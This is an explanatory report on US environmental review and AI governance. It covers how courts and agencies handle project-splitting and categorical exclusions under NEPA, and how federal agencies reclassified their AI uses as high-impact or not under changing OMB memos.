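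In late 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that the Council had never had authority to issue binding rules, though the Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Roundup* notes that other events soon overtook that ruling. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Carter-era order on which the Council had based its authority. In February the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective in April, including the connected actions rule that had decided the road and pipeline cases. It confirmed the withdrawal without changes in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*. In June 2026 it also withdrew 18 guidance memos, the oldest from 1976, according to Harvard EELP.

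The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* between these steps, in May 2025. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin. The federal railway regulator wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate because the regulator had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

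All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. The majority opinion's two main holdings, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, are that courts must show agencies "substantial deference" about the scope and contents of an impact statement, and that an agency need not study projects that are "separate in time or place" from the one under review. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that three justices, led by Justice Sotomayor, did not join that opinion. They reached the same result on the narrower ground that the regulator had no power to reject the railway over what its trains would carry.

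A year earlier, in another case, the Court had stopped deferring to agencies about what statutes mean, but the majority distinguished that situation from this one, as SCOTUSblog explains. Judges interpret the law for themselves, but when a statute gives an agency discretion, they ask only whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself reasonably. How far to extend a study is a matter of discretion. Judges will therefore probably defer to an agency's narrow definition of "the project" more often than they did in 2014.

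The facts still differ from those of the older splitting cases. Nobody had yet proposed the oil wells, and other agencies would decide whether to permit them. In Idaho, the Forest Service planned both the road and the sales. In the pipeline case, the overlapping projects were all either under review at FERC or under construction. Those projects are hard to call separate in time or place, so a court could probably still require a combined study of them.

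### Which of the older tests survive

| Test | Main legal basis | Position after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Connected actions | The Council's regulations | No longer a government-wide rule; an agency can keep it in its own procedures |
| Independent utility | Court rulings, with similar factors in highway rules | Still available to judges, who now owe more deference to the agency's view of the project |
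| Cumulative study of a new exclusion | The Council's definition of an exclusion | Much weaker, since the 2023 statute says only that the class "normally" has no significant effect |
| Extraordinary circumstances | The Council's regulations and agency procedures | Depends mainly on each agency's procedures |
| A reasoned explanation, supported by the record | The general statute on administrative decisions | Intact, though judges apply it with more deference |

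In 1976 the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative effect on a region. This principle does not depend on the Council's regulations, because the Court based it on the statute two years before the Council wrote them. The pipeline judges cited it, and a future challenger could rely on it without mentioning connected actions. Duquesne Law School's *NEPA, Reconsidered* similarly concludes that *Seven County* narrowed the study of indirect and cumulative effects without abolishing it.

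It is still unclear how judges will combine the old precedents with the new deference. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the standard, modified it or invented a new one. Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reported that few reviews written under the new procedures had yet reached the courts.

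### Whether the courts had overreached

Reformers welcomed the ruling as overdue. Schiff and Yates (2025) argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that Congress passed a modest procedural law and that lower courts, especially the Ninth Circuit, turned it into a way to stop construction. They point out that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenger. They say opponents learned to use lawsuits for delay, and agencies responded by writing about every imaginable effect in the hope that their reviews would survive in court. The majority shared this concern and called its ruling a "course correction".

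The railway supports their case, since construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled, more than three years after the regulator approved the project in December 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* cites an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of NEPA delays and litigation. The article's writers represented mining interests and presumably chose an extreme example, but a 17-year delay is still a serious problem.

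The argument is less persuasive against the rulings on splitting. Those courts asked FERC to review one pipeline upgrade as a single project, which did not require tracing distant consequences through other people's decisions. A single study might even have been shorter than four. *Bosworth* falls in between. The judges had good reason to object to an exclusion that officials chose first and justified afterwards, but the injunction also delayed work meant to protect towns from fire.

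Both sides cite win rates, which are poor evidence here. Schiff and Yates cite research finding that challengers won 42% of NEPA cases in the Ninth Circuit and 15% elsewhere during the George W. Bush years. The gap could reflect stricter judges or weaker reviews of western forest projects. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, has counted 13 published rulings since *Seven County* and puts the agencies' success rate at 92%. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and challengers may bring different cases once they know that judges will defer.

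All these figures leave out decisions that nobody challenged. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with money, a legal stake and knowledge of the decision, and agencies often apply categorical exclusions without telling the public. Some disputes also end before a judge can rule. In *Bosworth*, the Sierra Club originally challenged a fourth project, the removal of wind-felled trees from 760 acres of another forest. The Forest Service dropped the project, the Sierra Club withdrew that part of its case, and no court decided whether the exclusion properly covered the project.

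## Counts and audits: how often environmental review is skipped

Most federal projects go ahead under categorical exclusions. The Council on Environmental Quality estimates from agency information that these exclusions make up over 95% of all NEPA analyses each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Environmental assessments and full impact statements make up the rest, but the estimate does not separate the two.

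### What the rate counts

The best recent data cover energy. Zapatka and Landau calculated their figure of 91% from 31,508 energy reviews, which they sorted by level. The reviews came from a collection of about 60,000 that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre, had assembled and labelled with software. The laboratory says its labels are at least 90% accurate, so some reviews are probably in the wrong group.

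About 98% of those reviews come from two agencies, the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land. The collection has nearly complete records of exclusions and assessments only for these two. Coverage is thin for the Forest Service, the pipeline regulator FERC and the agency that oversees offshore drilling, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about them.

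The count also leaves out anything that never needed a NEPA decision. About 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, mostly without the federal involvement that would make NEPA apply. But many of the exclusions it does include are for office tasks or research grants, which nobody would expect an agency to study at length. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity tended to get closer review, as intended.

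The measured rate also depends on the unit counted. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, collected every oil and gas drilling decision that BLM's office in Buffalo, Wyoming, made under NEPA from 2011 to 2014. Just over half of the decisions were exclusions, but these approved only a quarter of the wells, because the projects that went through assessments were larger. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted drilling permits nationwide in *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) and found that 28% were approved through exclusions.

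| Unit | Total | Share under exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| All federal NEPA analyses in a year | Not given | Over 95% (estimate) |
| Energy reviews led by the Department of Energy | 19,370 | 96% |
| Energy reviews led by BLM | 11,375 | 87% |
| Drilling decisions in Buffalo, 2011–2014 | 176 | 53% |
| Wells approved by those decisions | 1,268 | 24% |
| Acres disturbed under those decisions | 6,675 | 36% |
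| BLM drilling permits nationally, fiscal years 2006–2008 | About 22,000 | 28% |

Bureau of Land Management headquarters reported 1,149 fewer exclusions than the Government Accountability Office found in the field offices' data, mainly because some offices had approved several wells with one document and counted it as one exclusion.

### Who creates an exclusion

An agency can create a categorical exclusion using evidence it compiles itself. *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026), guidance from the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, sets out the steps. The agency documents its evidence that a class of actions normally has no significant effect, consults the Council, usually for 30 days, and publishes a notice. The evidence may be past assessments that predicted no significant effect, another agency's exclusion for similar work,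 or the judgment of experienced staff.

Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". This test is based only on how often harm occurs, regardless of how severe it is, so a class of actions could arguably pass even if one in ten did serious damage. Under the guidance, agencies are supposed to check each action for extraordinary circumstances, but the guidance has no legal force.

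Since 2023 an agency has also been able to adopt an exclusion that another agency created. It must consult that agency, tell the public which exclusion it plans to use, and document the adoption. The Council advises against asking for public comment at this point. Its online tool lets officials search more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. If the original agency withdraws an exclusion, the adopter may keep using it as long as the reasoning behind it still holds. Adoption saves agencies from justifying the same exclusion twice, but an exclusion can end up being used in circumstances very different from those that justified it.

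Agencies may also combine several exclusions to cover one project, but only if they conclude that the project as a whole is unlikely to have a significant effect. This condition is meant to stop them from splitting a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless.

One of the two ways Congress creates exclusions is by directing an agency to write them. The agency still has to show that the class of actions is normally harmless. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies took about two years on average to finish these exclusions, and some never did. In 1995 Congress asked for exclusions for certain transport projects. The highway and transit agencies proposed them in 2000, received conflicting comments and gave up in 2002.

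Congress can instead write the exclusion into a statute, which takes effect at once. A statutory exclusion may cover actions with significant effects, and the agency generally cannot narrow it if the results are bad. Unless Congress provides for extraordinary circumstances, the agency may have to apply the exclusion even where it can foresee serious harm. The exclusion may therefore reflect a decision that speed matters more than study, so its frequent use does not show that the projects were safe.

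### The 2009 audit of oil and gas exclusions

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 contains five exclusions for oil and gas work. The one BLM used most covers a new well in a developed field if a plan or environmental document from the previous five years treated such drilling as foreseeable. Another covers individual surface disturbances of less than five acres, under certain conditions. The other three cover wells at recently drilled sites, pipelines in recently approved corridors, and minor maintenance. BLM told its staff not to check for extraordinary circumstances when they used any of the five.

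GAO examined the first three years, in which field offices used the exclusions to approve about 6,100 drilling permits and 800 other actions. The auditors drew a random sample of 215 decision documents and interviewed officials at the 11 busiest offices. GAO cautioned against generalising from the sample, so it does not give a national violation rate.

The auditors found six kinds of violation of the Act. In 31 cases, staff used one document to approve several wells, although the law refers to drilling "an oil or gas well", in the singular. They also applied the drilling exclusions to other work more than 140 times. One office approved a pipeline in 2007 by relying on a corridor dating from 1994, eight years after the time limit had passed. At 85% of the offices sampled, officials departed from BLM's own guidance, most often by failing to justify the exclusion properly.

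GAO found no intentional attempt to get around the law. It blamed unclear guidance and the lack of any national oversight. Staff also repeated mistakes from templates that some offices had written themselves. Confusion would also explain the errors that made more work for staff, who in 21 cases at three offices checked for extraordinary circumstances after BLM had told them not to. But most of the errors made approval easier, and decision documents would be unlikely to record a bad motive.

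Many violations were technical. An office that approved eight wells on one site with a single document could probably have approved them legally with eight separate documents. Other violations may have mattered more, since some groups of wells could have required an assessment. BLM officials thought they would have approved the projects anyway. GAO answered that NEPA exists to inform decisions, and that a fuller study might have changed a well's location or the conditions on its permit.

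The exclusions did not remove all scrutiny. BLM still inspected sites, and officials said specialists such as archaeologists did the same analysis as before but wrote less of it down. A typical exclusion saved only a few hours of staff time. But the exclusions openly permitted piecemeal development. In Pinedale, Wyoming, an official said the office had approved wells and their roads one at a time, without the study of combined effects that it would otherwise have needed.

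BLM tightened its guidance in 2010 to require the check for extraordinary circumstances. An oil and gas trade association sued, and in 2011 a federal court threw out the new guidance because BLM had issued it without the required public notice and procedures. BLM went back to its 2005 instructions, according to Capone and Ruple.

Capone and Ruple's own study tested whether the level of review affected how much land was disturbed. In Buffalo, wells in developed fields disturbed an average of 8.3 acres each when BLM used an exclusion, compared with 4.4 acres after an assessment. Larger well sites and more road building accounted for most of the gap. Capone and Ruple suggest that companies planning one small project at a time share fewer roads and facilities, and that neither the companies nor BLM faced much public pressure to limit the disturbance.

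The overall gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and BLM did not assign projects to a level of review at random. The assessments covered about 12 wells each and the exclusions fewer than four, so some of the saving may have come from scale. The study also compares the exclusions with 13 large projects that had full impact statements. It reports 2.7 acres per well for those projects, although its own totals for them work out to about half an acre per well. Both figures are lower than the one for assessments, but the size of that difference is unreliable.

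### The exclusion for BP's Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over 86 days, according to Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman. The Minerals Management Service, the regulator at the time, had used categorical exclusions to approve BP's exploration plan and drilling permits.

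The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) lists two full impact statements by the regulator from 2007, one on the national leasing program and one on a group of lease sales in the Gulf. The regulator then did a shorter assessment for the sale that included BP's site. When BP applied to drill, officials relied on these studies and wrote no analysis of what a spill at this particular well would do. Relying on earlier, broader studies in this way, known as tiering, is legal, but it depends on those studies being right about the later project.

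Those studies were optimistic. Both 2007 statements concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before it reached shore and have minimal effects. In 2000 the regulator had warned that controlling a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days, and had called for more research. BP's exploration plan put the worst case at 162,000 barrels a day. Another part of the regulator compared that figure with the cleanup capacity BP claimed, but nobody added the figure to the environmental documents.

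The regulator established the exclusion in 1986, when companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf. By 2010 they had drilled 3,754, and the work had become more complex and risky. The regulator also had little time for a fuller review, because a separate law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

The Council did not judge whether the individual reviews were adequate. It recommended that the regulator reconsider its deepwater exclusions, study individual sites more carefully and analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010), a commentary on the Council's findings, called the regulator's procedures chaotic. The Department of the Interior said staff had instructions not to use exclusions for similar deepwater drilling, even after its temporary drilling ban ended.

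The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* concluded that the regulator appeared to have followed its own procedure in exempting BP's plan, though no court had ever tested whether that procedure was lawful. The same plan would probably have received closer review in the eastern Gulf. According to a news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* (2010), BP was lobbying to expand the exemptions 11 days before the explosion. BP apparently valued the exemptions, but its lobbying isn't evidence that it or the regulator had applied this one too broadly.

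It is also unclear whether an assessment would have prevented the disaster. Officials might have repeated the assumptions of 2007, and NEPA would not have required them to refuse the plan, whatever they found. A better study could have prompted stronger precautions, but the immediate failure was that the device meant to seal the well did not activate.

### Projects just below a threshold

If people shrink or split projects to avoid review, there should be unusually many projects just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they count projects by size and estimate how many there would have been near the threshold without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the counts further away.

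Suppose a rule exempts projects of less than five acres. The curve predicts 34 projects between 4.5 and 5 acres and 32 between 5 and 5.5, but the records contain 70 and 8. That is 36 more than expected just below the threshold and 24 fewer just above it. The other 12 extra projects may have been reduced from more than 5.5 acres, or nobody may have proposed them if they had required a full review.

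Projects can cluster just below a review threshold for innocent reasons. People like round numbers, equipment comes in standard sizes, and another law may use the same cutoff. Officials may also have set the threshold at a size where projects already tended to stop. The best check is to compare project sizes before and after the threshold changes, because a cluster that moves with the threshold is hard to explain except as a response to it. Some owners may have responded by building less, which spares the environment some damage, while others only reported less. Inspectors can tell which by measuring the finished projects.

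The Wyoming study contains suggestive evidence of underreporting. Buffalo used the five-acre exclusion 15 times. In ten of those decisions, the documents left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities that the wells might later need, and the operator agreed to notify BLM if it had to add them. Five of the ten already involved more than four acres, so the missing facilities could have pushed them over the limit. Capone and Ruple point out that the operators had a clear incentive to leave things out, but do not accuse them of misrepresentation.

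Five decisions are far too few to establish bunching. Some may not have been just below the five-acre limit, since the 15 decisions averaged 5.9 acres and one reached 20.5. A decision can exceed five acres because the law limits each "individual" disturbance without defining the term, and GAO found that field offices interpreted it differently. An operator who can count three clearings as three disturbances has little need to make any of them smaller. A search for bunching would miss this kind of avoidance, because none of the clearings has to be close to five acres.

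### How to test a high exclusion rate

Zapatka and Landau point out that, with an exclusion rate of 91%, reforms that only speed up assessments and impact statements will affect a small share of federal energy decisions. The rate does not show how many of the exclusions were wrong. The Department of Energy's rate, for instance, may be higher than BLM's only because the department does more routine work.

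To find the error rate, an auditor would have to pick exclusions at random and check each one against the facts. If 300 checks found no mistakes, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all exclusions were wrong. In the energy data, which has roughly 28,700 exclusions, 1% would still be about 287 projects.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare disasters, which may matter more than all the ordinary errors combined. Suppose an agency excludes 10,000 drilling plans from review, saving $50,000 on each, or $500 million in total, and one of the wells then causes $10 billion of damage. Reviewing all the plans would have been worth the money only if the review of that well had at least a 5% chance of preventing the accident. A random sample of 300 plans would have only a 3% chance of including that well. For activities like deepwater drilling, an agency would do better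 to base the level of review on the worst plausible outcome, which BP had already estimated for Macondo.

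## Linked records: how US agencies reclassified their AI from year to year

US agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, and researchers have linked entries for the same systems across years. These links can show that an agency put a system in a covered category one year and took it out the next, which a count of exclusions from a single year cannot show. The White House rewrote the underlying rule between two of the lists, which makes it harder to explain why a system's category changed.

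### The federal rule and its replacement

Two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, have governed how federal agencies use AI. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, under President Biden. It replaced that memo in April 2025, under President Trump, with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Both require agencies to follow minimum practices for their most consequential AI or stop using it. Neither covers national security systems.

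The 2024 memo sorted this AI into two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The 2025 memo merged them into one, "high-impact". The main test in both is whether an AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to public services.

OMB doesn't define "principal basis", but under the 2025 memo AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't take a system out of that category just by having an official sign off. But a footnote allows that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being a principal basis for the result. The classification then depends on how heavily officials rely on the AI's output, which outsiders can rarely observe.

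Each memo also lists purposes that OMB presumes belong in the top category. Both lists include assessing whether offenders will reoffend, performing the medical functions of devices, and detecting fraud against government services. The 2024 list applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity's outcome. The 2025 list applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. The list was supposed to help agencies apply that same test, but they now have to apply the test themselves to know whether the presumption holds.

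For the invented benefits agency, the presumption would clearly apply under the 2024 wording, because its fraud-ranking system influences which claimants face an investigation. Under the 2025 wording, the agency's argument that the ranking decides nothing would also mean that it had no presumption to rebut.

An agency that accepts that its system is on the list can still rebut the presumption, and the 2025 memo made that easier too.

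| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rebut the presumption | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Evidence | A documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request, although the memo's closing table of deadlines also mentions annual reports |
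| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, under conditions |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, see more continuity than change between the memos and consider the set of covered systems largely the same. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House. But they note that the presumed list no longer includes election systems or many uses in education, such as software that detects cheating. The newer memo is about a third shorter, and they find it hard to tell whether some cuts reflect a policy choice or just editing.

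### Duties, pilots and waivers

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. An internal reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, let people appeal. Friedler and Selbst point out that the 2025 memo dropped earlier duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let them opt out of the AI. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the remaining practices.

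Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't cap the number of people or months, so an agency could describe a fairly large deployment as a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. A waiver requires a written risk assessment concluding that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

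Under the 2025 memo, declaring that a system was never high-impact takes less work (r in the earlier inequality) than obtaining a waiver for one that is. An agency that wanted to avoid review would probably read "principal basis" narrowly rather than seek a waiver.

### Early inventories

A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched in late 2022 for inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found none for 168 of them, or 76%.

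Many of those agencies may have had no AI to report. The researchers therefore separately checked 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI, and 23 of these had not published an inventory either. The housing department said it had no relevant AI uses, although the survey had identified at least one.

The border agency's face-matching system for travelers was missing from its parent department's inventory. Poor coordination or confusion about the rule is a likelier explanation than concealment, because the agency had built a public website about the system and published six privacy assessments of it.

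Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. The order's definition of AI was broad enough to include any technique designed to "approximate a cognitive task", and it exempted AI inside common commercial products without making clear which products qualified. The study relied on public documents, so it could have missed agencies' internal work. Several agencies published inventories or explanations after its findings first appeared in December 2022.

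### Matching entries across three inventories

By 2025 most large agencies were reporting, and the inventory had grown from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the latest growth came from better reporting or from new uses. She answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had expanded enormously. With so many new entries, a change in the overall share of high-impact AI shows very little about reclassification, so researchers have to follow individual systems.

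*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) links agencies' 2024 and 2025 AI records to trace how their classifications changed. (A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over, leaving traces of the older text.) Matching the records was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first paired entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles, which produced 1,162 matches. For the rest, software scored possible pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were. One researcher then reviewed the 186 most promising pairs and accepted 170, rejecting, for instance, the pairing of a climate change assessment tool with an asset assessment tool.

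The researchers matched 1,332 uses, 62% of the 2024 list, and did not assume that an unmatched system was new or discontinued. They also matched 254 uses between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 inventory did not classify systems by impact, so only the later pair of years can show a reclassification.

### Uses that left the top category

The 2025 inventory gave agencies three options: "high-impact", "not high-impact", and "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". The third was for uses on OMB's list that an agency decided did not meet the definition of high-impact. An appendix to the study by Das and colleagues shows how agencies classified each group of 2024 uses in 2025.

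| Classification in 2024 | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed but not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies called rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both in 2024, 228 became high-impact, 16 became "presumed but not" high-impact, and 28 became not high-impact. About one in six therefore left the top category and no longer had to report on assessments, monitoring or appeals. Uses in both 2024 categories were less likely to leave (9%) than those called only rights-impacting (24%), which is consistent with borderline cases moving most.

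The inventory's instructions required agencies to give a written reason for classifying a use as "presumed but not", but not for classifying it as "not high-impact". Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact", and those 18 included every such use at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Without a reason, outsiders cannot tell whether a change was a sound correction or was made for convenience.

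Agencies may not have properly reviewed all 228 uses that stayed. Across the whole 2025 inventory, they left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses (45%), 94 of which belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department completed most of its risk-management answers after the April 2026 deadline and moved the remaining uses to categories that did not require any.

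### The reasons agencies gave

Das and colleagues also read all 110 entries that agencies had labelled "presumed but not", including those with no match in 2024. Agencies had given justifications for 109 of them, using only 69 distinct texts.

All 32 of the Justice Department's entries used the same sentence, which begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and then repeats OMB's definition. One entry was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years, but had called it rights-impacting in 2024. That year, the department left the question about an impact assessment blank, and after the reclassification it no longer had to answer.

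The Justice Department accounts for most of the repetition. The other 77 justifications contained at least 68 distinct texts, so other agencies usually wrote a separate one for each system. The 2025 memo encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses, and a shared explanation might be reasonable for 32 similar tools. But an explanation that only restates the legal test is less informative, because it omits the facts behind the department's conclusion.

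Some other justifications cited a fact about the system, though not always a relevant one. Homeland Security wrote in one entry that staff could use the results only as investigative leads, not as a basis for enforcement action. That bears directly on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, but the agency did not explain how analysts weigh a match, and a lead can still determine whom officers investigate. The border agency wrote that face matching at airline check-in was optional for travelers. Making it optional may reduce the harm, but it doesn't change how much the airline or agency relies on the match. In several entries, the Energy Department wrote that the system was still in development and its impact was undetermined, which is a reason to postpone the decision but doesn't show that the impact is low.

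Agencies also classified similar systems differently. PATTERN is a score that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It had two entries in 2024, both marked rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both belong to the Justice Department and reported the same kind of output. The two offices may use the score differently, but it would presumably matter at least as much at the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners. The Department of Veterans Affairs also classified two Vivid medical devices differently, although it reported the same output for both, and it explained neither classification.

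Tools that decide which cases staff examine first, like the invented fraud-ranking system, are also hard to classify. The Social Security Administration, for example, has models that flag disability decisions with a high likelihood of error for closer review. Agencies classified almost half of such triage tools as high-impact.

### Moves in the other direction

Of the 1,045 uses that agencies placed in neither category in 2024, 143 were not in the equivalent category in 2025. Only 13 of these moved up to high-impact. Another 44 became "presumed but not", and agencies left the classification blank for the other 86.

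The 44 uses in the middle group gained no review duties, but the public record improved. Agencies acknowledged that these uses were on OMB's list and now had to give a reason for treating them as lower-impact. The inventory does not show whether the 86 blanks are unfinished paperwork or something else.

Moves down from the top category outnumbered moves up into it from the lower one by 44 to 13, even though the lower category was almost four times as large. Agencies' preference for less work could explain this imbalance, but so could a memo that narrowed the presumption and made it easier to rebut, even if every official applied it in good faith.

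### Off-the-shelf products and pilots

The 2025 inventory also changed how agencies report common commercial AI. In 2024, agencies marked in each entry whether the use was one of 19 routine tasks, such as summarizing a long report. In 2025, each agency instead completed a single form covering 20 such tasks. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explains that reporting every instance individually would be impracticable.

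That is a sensible reason, since thousands of employees may use the same assistant to shorten emails. But 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, and the form had no questions about what data Copilot handled or who checked its output. Das and colleagues found that the share of agencies reporting AI summaries of long documents rose from 39% to 87%. The new format probably caused some of that rise, because ticking a box once is easier than writing an entry.

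This change affected reporting and did not exempt any system from review. Agencies must still report each high-impact use individually, even if it relies on an ordinary commercial product. This safeguard works only if the agency notices when someone starts using a general-purpose AI assistant for, say, benefit decisions, and classifies that use correctly.

The linked records show little sign that agencies relabelled working systems as pilots to gain the exemption. Of 584 matched uses in operation in 2024, only five had become pilots by 2025. Over the same period, 51 pilots went into operation. The data can't show whether any agency kept a system in the pilot stage longer than necessary.

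### What might explain the 44 downward moves

The rule changed at the same time as the classifications, so the study cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of incentives. Some agencies may have been overcautious in 2024 and corrected themselves, and others may have stopped using the system. Agencies had retired 258 of the 1,332 matched uses by 2025, but the study does not report how many of the 44 were among them.

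Some reclassifications may also reflect how a department fills in its forms. Both inventories included a question about whether a system needed a security authorization. The Justice Department left it blank for every use in 2024 and answered it for every use in 2025, which accounted for 105 of the 110 new answers among matched uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 of the 89 answers that disappeared. It also deleted a detailed description of the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, although nothing indicates that the system had changed. If one office's habits can change dozens of answers at once, they could presumably change dozens of classifications too, without anyone trying to avoid review.

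Das and colleagues worked only from what agencies wrote and did not observe how officials used the systems. They chose the matching thresholds themselves because no established benchmark existed. Systems whose names changed substantially are more likely to be missing from the matched data. If agencies tended to rename systems when they reclassified them, the true rate of reclassification would be higher than one in six. The researchers read in detail only the uses in or near the top category, so their analysis provides little evidence about the quality of ordinary "not high-impact" decisions.

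The researchers recommend that agencies give each AI use a permanent identification number and explain publicly whenever a use enters or leaves the top category. The agency would name the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence it considered, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. An agency could still give a misleading answer, but an auditor could check its specific claims against the software and with the people who use it.

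## Case reports: US agencies that ruled their own AI low-impact

Journalists, auditors and groups that sue for government records have examined some of these classifications individually. Their reports cover far fewer systems than the linked inventories, but they add agencies' explanations, changes from one yearly list to the next and some internal records.

### Rebutting the presumption

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 AI uses for 2025 and classified two as high-impact. It decided that another 13 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses of their kind are. High-impact uses made up 23% of the list at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. A low share can be appropriate for an agency like NASA, which reported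 one high-impact use out of 425 but makes few decisions about individual members of the public. HHS makes many such decisions, and OMB's definition of high-impact specifically includes effects on human health and safety.

HHS placed four AI uses in the top categories in 2024, but none of them was on its 2025 high-impact list. One was a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir for the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after unaccompanied migrant children. When border officers separate a child from a parent, they must send the office certain details about the parent. These arrive as free text and are sometimes incomplete. The tool extracts the details and checks whether any are missing. HHS classified it as safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, HHS decided that the tool was narrowly focused on extracting data and that its output was not a principal basis for any significant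 decision.

That explanation at least describes what the software does, but not what staff do with the result, including whether anyone would notice if the software recorded the wrong parent.

HHS gave nearly the same reason for a tool that reads "notices of concern" about the safety of children the office has released. The office received hundreds of these notices a day and had too few people to read them. In 2024 HHS had described a tool that would also recommend which notices to handle first. The 2025 list has a very similar entry under a new title, but it doesn't mention recommending an order. If the office dropped that function, the lower classification is reasonable, because extracting text matters less than deciding which notices to handle first. If only the description changed, the system still needs review. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

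Homeland Security more often rebutted the presumption that an AI use is high-impact. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 uses in the department's January 2026 inventory. The department classified 55 as high-impact and 134 as not high-impact. The other 49 were presumed high-impact, but the department determined that they were not.

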